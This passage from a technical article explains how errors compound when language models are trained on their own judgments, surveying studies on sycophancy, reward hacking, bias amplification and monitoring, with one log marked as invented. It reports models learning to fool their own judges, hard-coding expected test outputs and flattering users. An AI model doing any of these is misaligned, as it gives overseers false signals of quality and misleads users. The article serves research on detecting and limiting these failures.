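If a judge slightly overrates flattering answers, one round of training trains the policy to flatter people a little more often. The next round starts from that policy, and the judge probably still overrates flattery, so an error too small to notice at first can grow.

### How a constant error compounds

The formula for the best policy shows how fast this could happen. Suppose each round uses the previous round's model as its reference and reaches the exact optimum of reward minus penalty. Then

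$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reward stays the same, every round applies the same factor again, and after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Running $T$ rounds with a penalty of $\beta$ in each would give the same policy as a single round with a penalty of $\beta/T$, so four rounds move the model as far as one round with a quarter of the penalty.

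Suppose that 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that the judge scores them $\beta$ points higher than equally good answers that don't (half a point if $\beta = 0.5$). The odds of flattery start at 1 to 9, and each round multiplies them by $e$, or about 2.7.

| Rounds | Flattering answers, previous model as reference | Flattering answers, starting model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
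| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 45% | 23% |
| 3 | 69% | 23% |
| 4 | 86% | 23% |

If the starting model remains the reference in every round, the share stays at 23%, because the optimum depends only on the reference and the reward, not on the weights a round starts from.

Real improvements compound in the same way, which is why developers run several rounds. Whether a trait becomes more or less common depends on its net effect on the score. If the judge adds a point for a flattering answer's warm tone but takes off 1.2 points for the flattery, flattering answers become rarer every round.

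Real training stops short of the optimum this calculation assumes, so the factor per round is smaller. If each round raised the odds of flattery by 30%, four rounds would bring it to 24%, not 86%. The formula also leaves out the effect that training on one kind of question has on answers to others.

The calculation also assumes that the judge's error stays the same. When the judge shares the policy's weights, its standards change too, so a fixed reference no longer guarantees a fixed result. If the judge's undeserved bonus for flattery doubled, flattery would rise from 23% to 45%. A score from 1 to 5 limits the bonus to 4 points. With $\beta = 1$, that limit would keep flattery at or below 86% if the reference is fixed, but flattery would still approach 100% if the reference moves.

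Errors that change direction from round to round accumulate much more slowly than constant ones, because they partly cancel out. After 16 rounds, a constant error has shifted the log-odds 16 times as far as it did in one round, while independent random errors of the same size have typically shifted them only about four times as far.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Some methods replace the judge prompt with a majority vote. The policy answers each question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

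Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. The researchers trained it separately on three sets of problems and tested it on three competitions not in the training data.

At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did in training with the correct answers. The best score was about twice the original model's on all three training sets, and on two of them it roughly matched the best score from training with correct answers.

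The third set, DAPO, is harder and contains about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept improving the model. When accuracy collapsed, the model's reward for agreeing with itself and its distance from the original model both jumped. The model now wrote almost random text and gave the same final answer to every problem. Training for more than two passes through one of the easier sets also led to a collapse.

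Besides making each wrong answer more consistent, training can lead a model to give the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this earns the maximum reward and may be easier to learn than solving hard problems. The training included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but its weight, $\beta$, was only 0.001. At the exact optimum, a one-point reward would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty offered almost no protection.

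Another of their experiments shows that the collapse depended on the labels changing with the policy. They took the majority answers from the original model once, before training, and rewarded the policy for matching those, so it could no longer earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was about as good as with continually updated votes.

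The number of training problems also seems to matter. When they trained the model on the 30 problems of one competition, it settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. Once all the answers to a problem agree, they earn the same reward and the training signal disappears. With thousands of fresh problems, the model can always earn more reward by making its answers agree more. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), a broader study of rewards that come from the model itself, also reports early success followed by collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent the collapse.

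### When wrong votes cancel out

The early gains come surprisingly close to those from correct answers, even though the majority answer is often wrong on hard problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at how errors add up over a batch of problems.

Each problem contributes a gradient, a vector that gives the direction in which training on that problem would move the weights. The model moves along the sum of these vectors. For $B$ vectors $v_i$ with mean squared length $s^2$ and average alignment $\rho$,

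$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2 \big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

The length of the sum grows as $\sqrt{B}$ if the vectors point in unrelated directions ($\rho = 0$), and eventually as $B$ if they share a direction. In a large batch, a signal shared by many problems can therefore outweigh errors specific to each problem, even if those errors are common.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the gradients from correct answers had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors from using majority votes instead had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. In all five models tested, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error.

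Wilson and colleagues then gave a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, several kinds of faulty label. In the table, 1 means that the faulty labels would move the model in the same direction as correct ones, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative value means partly the opposite direction. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

| Source of the labels | Labels wrong | Agreement with the correct direction |
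|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, some reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Separate reward model | – | 0.98 |

The length rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. It made no more mistakes than randomly reversing labels did, but its mistakes all pushed the model toward shorter answers. A judge that consistently prefers long, confident or flattering answers also makes errors that push the model in one direction, though the effect is probably milder. The separate reward model had preferences of this kind, and its update moved the model in only a slightly wrong direction. The experiment didn't test a language model prompted to act as a judge.

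Training on some problems can also correct wrong majority answers on others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a mathematics test. After 20 steps of training on votes about other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, roughly three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The theory of sharpening, which treats each question separately, can't explain this.

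Training on correct answers still produced a better model than training on votes. On the full test of 500 problems, it raised accuracy with a majority vote over 64 answers from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it to 77.2%. The errors from successive steps were slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than random errors would.

Wilson and colleagues' runs may have ended before a collapse could begin. They covered about 5,000 problems (20 steps of 256), while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, the randomness of the model's output was already rising sharply after step 15.

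The results also depend on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With rewards based on the model's own outputs, Qwen models improved in mathematics and science, which their pretraining had covered well. They did not improve on the graph puzzles, and Llama models did not improve on any of the three.

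In these experiments, a quickly rising reward was a sign of poor learning. In runs with only eight mathematics problems and correct labels, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's reward levelled off after 55 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's took 302 steps, and that model learned far more. Rahman and colleagues found that models whose reward levelled off early often reached the right answer through reasoning that didn't support it. Teaching a Llama model to write out its reasoning, before reinforcement learning began, let it improve even with the weaker rewards.

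### What one round does to a flawed model

Mathematics problems have known answers, so these studies could count errors directly. Flaws in behaviour are harder to measure. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, therefore gave models known flaws before testing what self-training did to them. The two researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, made 108 flawed models from open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used four flaws:

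- **Sycophancy**, agreeing with a user who is wrong. In one test question, the user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)
- **Reward hacking**, such as writing code that only returns the values a test expects.
- **Emergent misalignment**, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example, in this case risky financial advice.
- **A spurious correlation**, rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance".

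The flawed model then wrote answers to new prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those answers. They compared seven methods over 602 runs. Five differ in how they produce the training answers. The other two train the model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong suggestion.

In self-refinement, the model wrote a draft, improved it and trained on the improved version. In this version of self-rewarding, the model wrote one answer, scored it from 0 to 5 and trained on the answer with the score written in front. The control was plain self-training, in which the model wrote one answer by choosing the most likely token at each step and trained on it unchanged. The table gives average changes in percentage points for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

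| Flaw | Rate before | Self-refinement | Self-rewarding | Plain self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +7.8 | +6.0 | −0.7 |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −11.6 | −1.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −5.3 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +0.1 | −2.7 | +1.2 |

Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, while reward hacking fell in 63% and emergent misalignment in 72%. The two methods based on misleading cues had the largest effects, reducing reward hacking by about 50 points and raising sycophancy by 10 and 19 points.

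The control is weak evidence that training on the model's own text does not raise sycophancy unless the text is also refined or scored. When Africa and Mani matched the control runs with runs on the same models, neither self-refinement nor self-rewarding differed significantly from the control. Results had standard deviations of 14 to 17 points over about 25 runs per method, so each average has a standard error of about 3 points.

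The rise in sycophancy also depended heavily on the starting model. Averaged over the five answer-writing methods, sycophancy rose 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained only to predict text, but fell 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned result is more relevant to most of the systems described so far, since self-judging usually requires a model that can follow instructions. The base model result matters to developers who train a base model on its own outputs before other post-training.

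At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose instead of falling in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points. Emergent misalignment fell by 22.2 points, and sycophancy rose by 8.2. Each run used a single random seed, but the results are a reason not to assume that findings from small models hold for large ones.

Training can reduce one flaw in a model while making the model less safe in other ways. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests where lower scores are safer, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

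### Why choosing high scores explained little

Africa and Mani first looked for an explanation in how the methods select answers. Let $S$ be an answer's score and $M$ equal 1 if the answer shows the flaw. They define

$$\eta(s) = \Pr(M = 1 \mid S = s)$$

which is the share of answers with score $s$ that are flawed. They prove that if $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, choosing the highest-scoring of $k$ answers can't reduce the flaw, and that a larger $k$ can only leave it the same or make it more common. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

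Suppose 40% of the answers in the higher-scoring half are flawed and 20% of those in the lower half, so the overall rate is 30%. The higher-scoring of two answers comes from the higher half three times in four, so selecting it raises the rate to 35%. Selecting the highest-scoring of four raises it to 39%.

In the experiments, however, $\eta$ barely changed with the score. For reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, the share of flawed answers ranged only from 47% to 56% across score groups. Choosing among more candidates didn't consistently help either. On a Llama 3.1 8B model with reward hacking, self-rewarding reduced the flaw by 22.0 points with one candidate but only 7.3 points with sixteen.

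Africa and Mani conclude that most of the changes came from a shift in the whole distribution of training text, rather than from picking one answer over another. That fits the fall in reward hacking under plain self-training. They also found that sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. A model trained to be consistent may keep a behaviour that is already uniform and lose one that varies. This account is plausible, but the researchers say a complete explanation is still missing.

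When a separate reward model chose among the answers, sycophancy still rose in 18 of 20 runs, though only by 1.5 points on average. A flaw can therefore grow even when the policy and judge do not share weights.

We can learn little about Yuan and colleagues' method from Africa and Mani's self-rewarding result, despite the name. Yuan and colleagues used DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, while in Africa and Mani's main experiments the model trained on its single answer even if the score was low. The proposition about selection doesn't apply when there is only one candidate. The experiment also had just one round, so it shows how a flaw can change but not whether the change compounds.

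### Passing a trait from model to model

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran many rounds of finetuning in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a gloomy view of Nvidia's shares. Each model then produced training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

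In the supervised experiments, each round fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on text from the previous round. Traits mostly faded or stayed the same. When the models wrote free-form documents, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs.

The exceptions in supervised training on conversations were sensitive to small changes. A model trained on 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more superstitious over the rounds, but with 26 examples the trait almost vanished. Roe and colleagues repeated the run in which the trait had grown ten times with different random seeds, and it didn't grow in any of them. In the same test for sycophancy, the trait grew in five of ten repeats. When they also retrained the first model, neither trait grew in any repeat.

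Sampling noise may explain some of this amplification, which appeared mainly when each round used only 30 or 40 new examples. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. Small samples can therefore make a trait more or less common by chance, even without a judge that favours it. With 250 or 1,000 examples per round, one of the traits stayed roughly constant.

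Amplified traits usually came with worse writing. In one run, the model scored near the maximum for superstition, but its answers were mostly lucky emojis.

### When preference training amplifies a trait

DPO gave very different results. Each round started from the previous round's model, which was also the reference model. That model generated the preferred answers, and the initial model generated the rejected ones. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew in most settings, sometimes to an extreme. The judge still rated most answers as coherent, although sentences often became very short.

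When each round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The only exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the trait grew through the second round and then stopped.

The experiment always counted the newest model's output as the winner, without anyone judging the answers, to represent users who keep preferring a trait. The results show how a constant preference can compound, but not whether a model prompted as judge would have that preference.

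Restarting changes the reference model, so the earlier derivation might seem to explain the contrast completely. It doesn't, because the reward in this experiment also changes as the models change. With unlimited data, always preferring the previous model's answers to the initial model's is equivalent to the reward $\log(\pi_{t-1}/\pi_0)$. The optimum of DPO is then

$$\pi_t \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

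If the previous model is the reference, each round multiplies the trait's total shift in log-odds by $1 + 1/\beta$. If the initial model is the reference, the factor is $1/\beta$. For $\beta = 0.1$, which Roe and colleagues used, the factors are 11 and 10, so the trait should grow rapidly in both cases.

The likely reason it didn't is that each round stops well before the optimum. Continuing from the previous model adds to the distance already covered, whereas a restarted model has to cover that distance again. The exception fits this explanation, since a large dataset and a constant learning rate let a single round move the model further. Restarting may therefore protect a model less if each round trains for longer.

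### Stereotypes in synthetic text

A bias can also grow without a judge or any preference data. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on human-written biographies from 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then completed biographies from their first 30 tokens and trained on the completed texts. The researchers measured how accurately it identified people's professions and used an index to measure how much that accuracy differed between men and women.

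When training continued from the latest model, the index rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The differences followed existing stereotypes, with the gap growing in women's favour for nurses and in men's favour for professors. The model also got better at predicting its training text, so the growing bias did not show up in the usual measure of training progress. However, accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 42% to 32%.

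When training restarted each round, the index rose less steadily and ended at 17.9. In another version, where the model wrote biographies from a few examples and training continued from the latest model, the index climbed to 18.8 after two rounds and then fell to 13.5. By then the model scored about as well as chance on the general knowledge test and had become worse at identifying professions, so the lower index was hardly an improvement. Proskurina and colleagues tested only this model, and much larger ones may behave differently.

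### Why the studies disagree

Africa and Mani found that sycophancy rose after a single round of supervised training, while Roe and colleagues rarely saw a trait grow over many rounds. The results differ partly because Roe and colleagues required a rise of at least 15 points, so rises of 6 or 8 points would not count. The two scales also measure different things.

The two studies also trained on different text. Roe and colleagues used whatever the previous model had written. The closest equivalent in Africa and Mani's study is plain self-training, which left sycophancy almost unchanged too. Their other methods first rewrote, scored or selected answers, which could push the text in a consistent direction. Africa and Mani also kept training the flawed model, so the flaw didn't have to be passed to a clean model through the training text.

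The origin of a trait probably matters too. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe a result from the study of language change. If each learner in a chain learns from the previous one's output, and all of them start with the same assumptions, what they pass on gradually comes to reflect those assumptions. They also cite a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training strengthens a model's initial biases in the same way, if the model learns approximately by Bayes' rule.

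This would explain why traits that Roe and colleagues added by fine-tuning tended to fade when each round restarted from a model without them, while gender stereotypes, which Qwen had learned in pretraining, grew even with restarts. It would also mean that restarting doesn't protect against a bias in the initial model. Guo, Wu and Yiu's own experiments are consistent with this. They restarted from the base model in each of ten rounds, and the structure of the text still deteriorated when they trained on everything the model had written.

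None of these experiments ran the complete self-rewarding loop on a deliberately flawed model. Africa and Mani used a judge prompt but ran only one round, without preference pairs. Roe and colleagues ran multiple rounds with preference pairs but had no judge. Yuan and colleagues' loop had all three, and they recorded answer length, which judges tend to favour. Length rose by 42% in the first round of self-judged training and by 64% in the second. The second round used 75% more preference pairs, which may explain the faster growth, and some of the added length may have improved the answers.

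## Detecting and limiting the growth of errors

A judge's scores can rise because the answers are improving or because the policy has learned to exploit the judge. To tell which is happening, a developer has to measure other things after every round, including at least one that doesn't depend on the model.

### What to record each round

| Record | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
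| The model's own score | Average over the round's answers | It rises faster than the external check |
| External check | Tests, known answers or human graders, on prompts kept out of training | It falls or stops rising |
| Answer length | Median, and the longest tenth | Growth without better audited quality |
| Diversity | Number of different answers in 16 samples per prompt | A steady fall |
| Distance from the starting model | Average of $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$ over the current model's answers | A sudden jump |
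| Agreement with earlier judges | Share of answer pairs that both judges rank in the same order | A steady fall |
| Unwanted traits | A fixed set of prompts for each trait, such as questions where the user suggests a wrong answer | A steady rise |

Saving each round's judge and a fixed set of the starting model's answers helps show whether the judge or the policy has changed. If the new judge scores those old answers higher than the first judge did, the judging standard has shifted, as it did in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. If the first judge scores the new answers higher than the old ones, the policy has changed, though perhaps only to suit that judge.

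An average score can hide a few bad answers with very high scores. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined runs in which a policy learned from a teacher model's scores. It sorted the starting model's answers into ten groups by score and checked each group for correctness, length and repetition. In the setting that collapsed, pathological answers were rare at first, but the teacher scored them highly, so training made them common. Leaving such answers out of training allowed the runs to recover, and starting from a cleaner model prevented the collapse.

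### An illustrative log

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a real run in which the reward and the external check diverged. Around step 500, an agent trained on a reward for its behaviour got about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had reached 0.50, but its held-out accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. The developers suspected that the length limit was cutting answers short, but training collapsed again after they doubled the limit, and they concluded that the reward was at fault.

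The next log is invented. After each round, graders from outside the loop check 400 answers to prompts that the training doesn't use.

| Round | Judge passes | Graders pass | Gap (points) | Median length (words) | Pairs ranked as by the first judge | Agrees with a user's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 62% | 4 | 210 | – | 14% |
| 1 | 72% | 65% | 7 | 230 | 92% | 15% |
| 2 | 81% | 64% | 17 | 290 | 85% | 20% |
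| 3 | 88% | 65% | 23 | 370 | 77% | 27% |
| 4 | 93% | 63% | 30 | 450 | 70% | 33% |

The judge's pass rate rises by 27 points, while the graders' rate stays within 3 points of its starting value. Meanwhile, the answers double in length and the model agrees with users' mistakes more than twice as often.

### A stopping rule

If the graders pass a share $p$ of $n$ answers, the 95% margin of error is

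$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 answers, this margin is at most 4.9 percentage points, at $p = 0.5$. The rise from 62% to 65% in the log is therefore no evidence of improvement. Halving the margin would take 1,600 answers.

If each audit uses different prompts, the margin for the difference between two rounds is up to 6.9 points. It is better to use the same 400 prompts every time. If a quarter of them then change from pass to fail or back, the margin is again 4.9 points. The judge scores thousands of answers, so its pass rate has little sampling error, and most of the uncertainty in the gap comes from the audit.

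A simple rule is to stop after any round in which one of these is true:

- The audited score is more than 5 points below its best so far.
- The gap has grown by more than 5 points since the start, and the audited score hasn't risen by more than 5.

In the log, the gap has grown by 3 points after round 1 and by 13 after round 2, so the loop stops there. The developer should keep the starting model, since neither round produced a reliably better one.

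The rule will sometimes stop a good run by chance, so a second audit of 400 answers is worthwhile before discarding weeks of training. The rule can also miss rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, an audit of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no dangerous answers, so the log needs separate tests for particular traits. If people grade the answers at five minutes each, an audit takes about 33 hours.

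Early stopping can prevent accuracy from collapsing, but it doesn't make the judge any harder to fool. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics. The reward was the log-probability that the same model would reply "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the model was trained with known answers. When they kept training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise, and the solutions now included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

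Tuning the training settings may not help much either. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found that when a model collapsed depended on how well its confidence matched its accuracy at the start, rather than on engineering choices. The paper uses the step at which a model collapses as a quick estimate of how much that model would gain from training on correct answers.

### CREAM: softening doubtful preferences

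DPO treats every preference as certain, even if the judge would reverse it a round later. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) reduces that certainty when the model's rankings change between rounds.

In each round, the model writes five answers to each prompt. The current model and the previous round's model both rank them, using how much training has raised each answer's probability rather than a judge prompt. Let $C$ be the share of answer pairs that both models rank in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The model then trains on each pair in both directions:

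$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

Five answers make ten pairs, so if the models agree on eight, $C$ is 0.8. In ordinary DPO, widening the gap between the two answers always lowers the loss. The loss that uses $C$ is lowest when the preferred answer leads by $\ln(C/(1-C))$, which is 1.39 for $C = 0.8$. At $C = 0.5$ the best lead is zero, so the model learns no preference from the pair.

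The table gives Llama-3's average accuracy on five tests of science, everyday knowledge and mathematics.

| Rounds of preference training | Plain self-rewarding (%) | CREAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

CREAM prevented the collapse, though its accuracy also slipped after the third round. The method needs little extra computation because the previous model only has to process answers that the current one has already written.

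Agreement between rounds does not guarantee accuracy. If both models rank flattering answers higher, $C$ is high and training on that preference continues almost unchanged. The method also uses one average for the whole round, so it softens clear and doubtful preferences equally. With the weaker Llama-2, CREAM reached only 50.5% after two rounds, compared with 40.1% for plain self-rewarding and 59.4% for an outside reward model that could also use the tasks' labels.

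### Temporal Self-Rewarding: keeping the answers apart

As the policy improves, its worst answers improve too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the training pairs. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold. This weakens DPO, whose update is proportional to

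$$\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

The two terms nearly cancel when the answers are alike. Their method therefore takes answers from different stages of training:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
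3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the current model scores one of these above its own best, that answer becomes the preferred one. DPO on the updated pairs then turns the current model into the next one.

Each round trains two models, so two rounds were compared with four of ordinary self-rewarding. The two rounds reached a length-adjusted win rate of 27.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.9% for the four ordinary ones. Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers, since four rounds that used them without the future model reached 25.7%. With Llama 70B the advantage was smaller, at 38.7% against 35.6%.

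Keeping the training signal strong may also strengthen errors. In Roe and colleagues' preference experiments, the rejected answers came from the initial model too, and unwanted traits grew. If the current model's answers are longer or more flattering than the initial model's, training on each round's pairs can reinforce that difference. Average answer length in the Temporal Self-Rewarding runs rose from 1,324 to 2,063, but two rounds are too few to show whether the increase would continue.

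### Restarting, and its cost in quality

Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the initial model. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, May 2026) found that repeated restarts could reduce a bias but also slowed improvements in quality.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, for prompts containing the phrase "can you", its good answers tended to include the word "AI" and its poor ones didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by quality. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. Preference training on the rankings still raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. The rankings showed which answers were better but not why, so the training reinforced the word along with the quality.

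The researchers then repeated the process for five rounds. Each time, they added comparisons of the latest best model's answers, trained a new reward model on all the data and trained the initial model again. Use of the word rose quickly towards 100% in the first three rounds, rose more slowly in the fourth and largely stopped rising in the fifth. By then, both answers in many new comparisons contained the word, so it no longer predicted which answer would win. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

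Two reward models designed to resist such accidental associations produced a similar trade-off. The policies trained with them used the word in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third such reward model, made by averaging the weights of several reward models, the policy won over 90% of comparisons but used the word in every answer.

This experiment used GPT-4.1 and separate reward models, and the researchers created the association on purpose. It still shows that a fair judge isn't enough to stop a bias from growing if the policy's good answers share an unwanted trait. When the biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the bias didn't grow. Adding pairs that differ only in the unwanted trait might therefore help, if the developer knows which trait to look for.

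### Frozen judges and critics that fall behind

Shafayat and colleagues made training more stable by freezing the majority answers, while Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between live and frozen copies of Qwen3 as judge. A frozen judge can still fail, as when accuracy peaked and then declined with frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 models as judges. There is less direct evidence for moving-average judges, since most of the relevant experiments averaged the weights of a teacher rather than a judge.

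A critic that explains failures can also become outdated. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in four environments and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the agents' failures early, midway and late in training. The common kinds of failure changed as the agents improved.

They therefore train the critic alongside the policy. For each attempt, the critic reads the attempt and its score from an external reward, then writes eight critiques. The policy tries again after each one. If the score goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$, the critic's reward is

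$$\ln\frac{1 - s_0 + 0.1}{1 - s_1 + 0.1}$$

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 receives a reward of 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 receives only 0.05. Small corrections to nearly perfect attempts are therefore still rewarded late in training. The table gives scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Critic | Online shopping | Household tasks | Science simulator | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
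| Frozen | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Updated with the policy | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

On household and science tasks, using the frozen critic gave worse results than using no critic. Updating the critic takes a lot of computation, because every attempt leads to eight critiques and eight new attempts, all with external scores. The updated critic started from the same model as the policy but had its own weights, so the experiment doesn't test a critic that shares all its weights with the policy. Li and colleagues warn that both models could inherit errors in the external reward.

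Chen, Yan and colleagues report a similar problem with fixed rubrics in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (October 2026). In their system, the same model carries out tasks, finds weaknesses and rewrites the agent's prompts, tools and memory, but its weights never change. Average success on unseen tasks was 45.8% without a rubric, 44.4% with a fixed one and 53.7% with one updated each round. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. But in the knowledge-work tasks they examined, the fixed rubric covered fewer of the agent's current failures as the rounds went on.

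The system accepts a change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by more than 5 points. This check is sensible, but the validation sets had only 26 to 98 tasks. With 36 tasks, a gain of two tasks is enough, and that could often happen by chance.

A fixed judge may work well for questions with one right answer, because the standard doesn't need to change. A critic that diagnoses failures has to change as those failures change, and its updates need outside evidence, such as the checkable problems Moonshot uses to update Kimi K2's critic.

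### Length limits and human data

The simplest way to keep answers from growing longer is the short-answer rule from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. It needs no extra model calls, but it doesn't reduce flattery or false confidence, and it can reject an answer that needed the extra length.

Mixing in human data may do little to limit a bias. Hahm and colleagues combined ordinary human preference data with pairs in which only the preferred answer contained "AI". When these pairs made up just 5% of the data, the resulting reward model increased the word's frequency about as much as one trained on the original biased data. They measured this by choosing the highest-scoring of several answers, without repeated training.

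Using fixed reference answers avoids the problem of inflated judge scores but limits the model's gains. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a method called SPIN, which always treats a dataset's answer as better than the model's own. After four rounds, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate was 8.9%, barely above the starting model's 8.7%.

### Anchoring the judge

Giving the judge a few correct answers can be enough to prevent a collapse. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long run but included the correct answer in some of the judge's prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

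The reward is the log-probability that the judge answers "Yes", which may explain why so few anchored questions were enough. If the judge sees the right answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 1% for a wrong one, the reward is −4.6. If the judge is fooled and gives "Yes" a probability of 99%, the reward is −0.01. Wrong answers therefore lose heavily on the anchored questions. On the other questions, a trick that every answer uses gains nothing under GRPO. The experiment covered only school mathematics, and known answers to mathematics problems may not stop a policy from learning tricks that work on essays.

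It also matters which answers a developer checks. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong self-generated labels as the main cause of collapse and compares ways of choosing which of them to correct. Correcting the labels that would change the training signal most gave the largest gain, while training still collapsed with the other methods, including random choice. The comparison used the right labels to choose, so in practice a developer would have to estimate which corrections matter most.

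For tasks without a right answer, an outside rubric can serve as the anchor. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, train a model to write its own rubric and then an answer that meets it. A separately trained verifier checks the answer against both that rubric and one from a dataset. The reward is

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{dataset}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{self}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

The last term is highest when the model writes ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen, so the model can't get full marks by writing one easy criterion. It could still write ten easy ones, and then only the dataset's rubric would distinguish good answers from bad. The method beat training on the dataset's rubrics alone by an average of 3.9 points on three instruction-following tests.

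### When a second model helps

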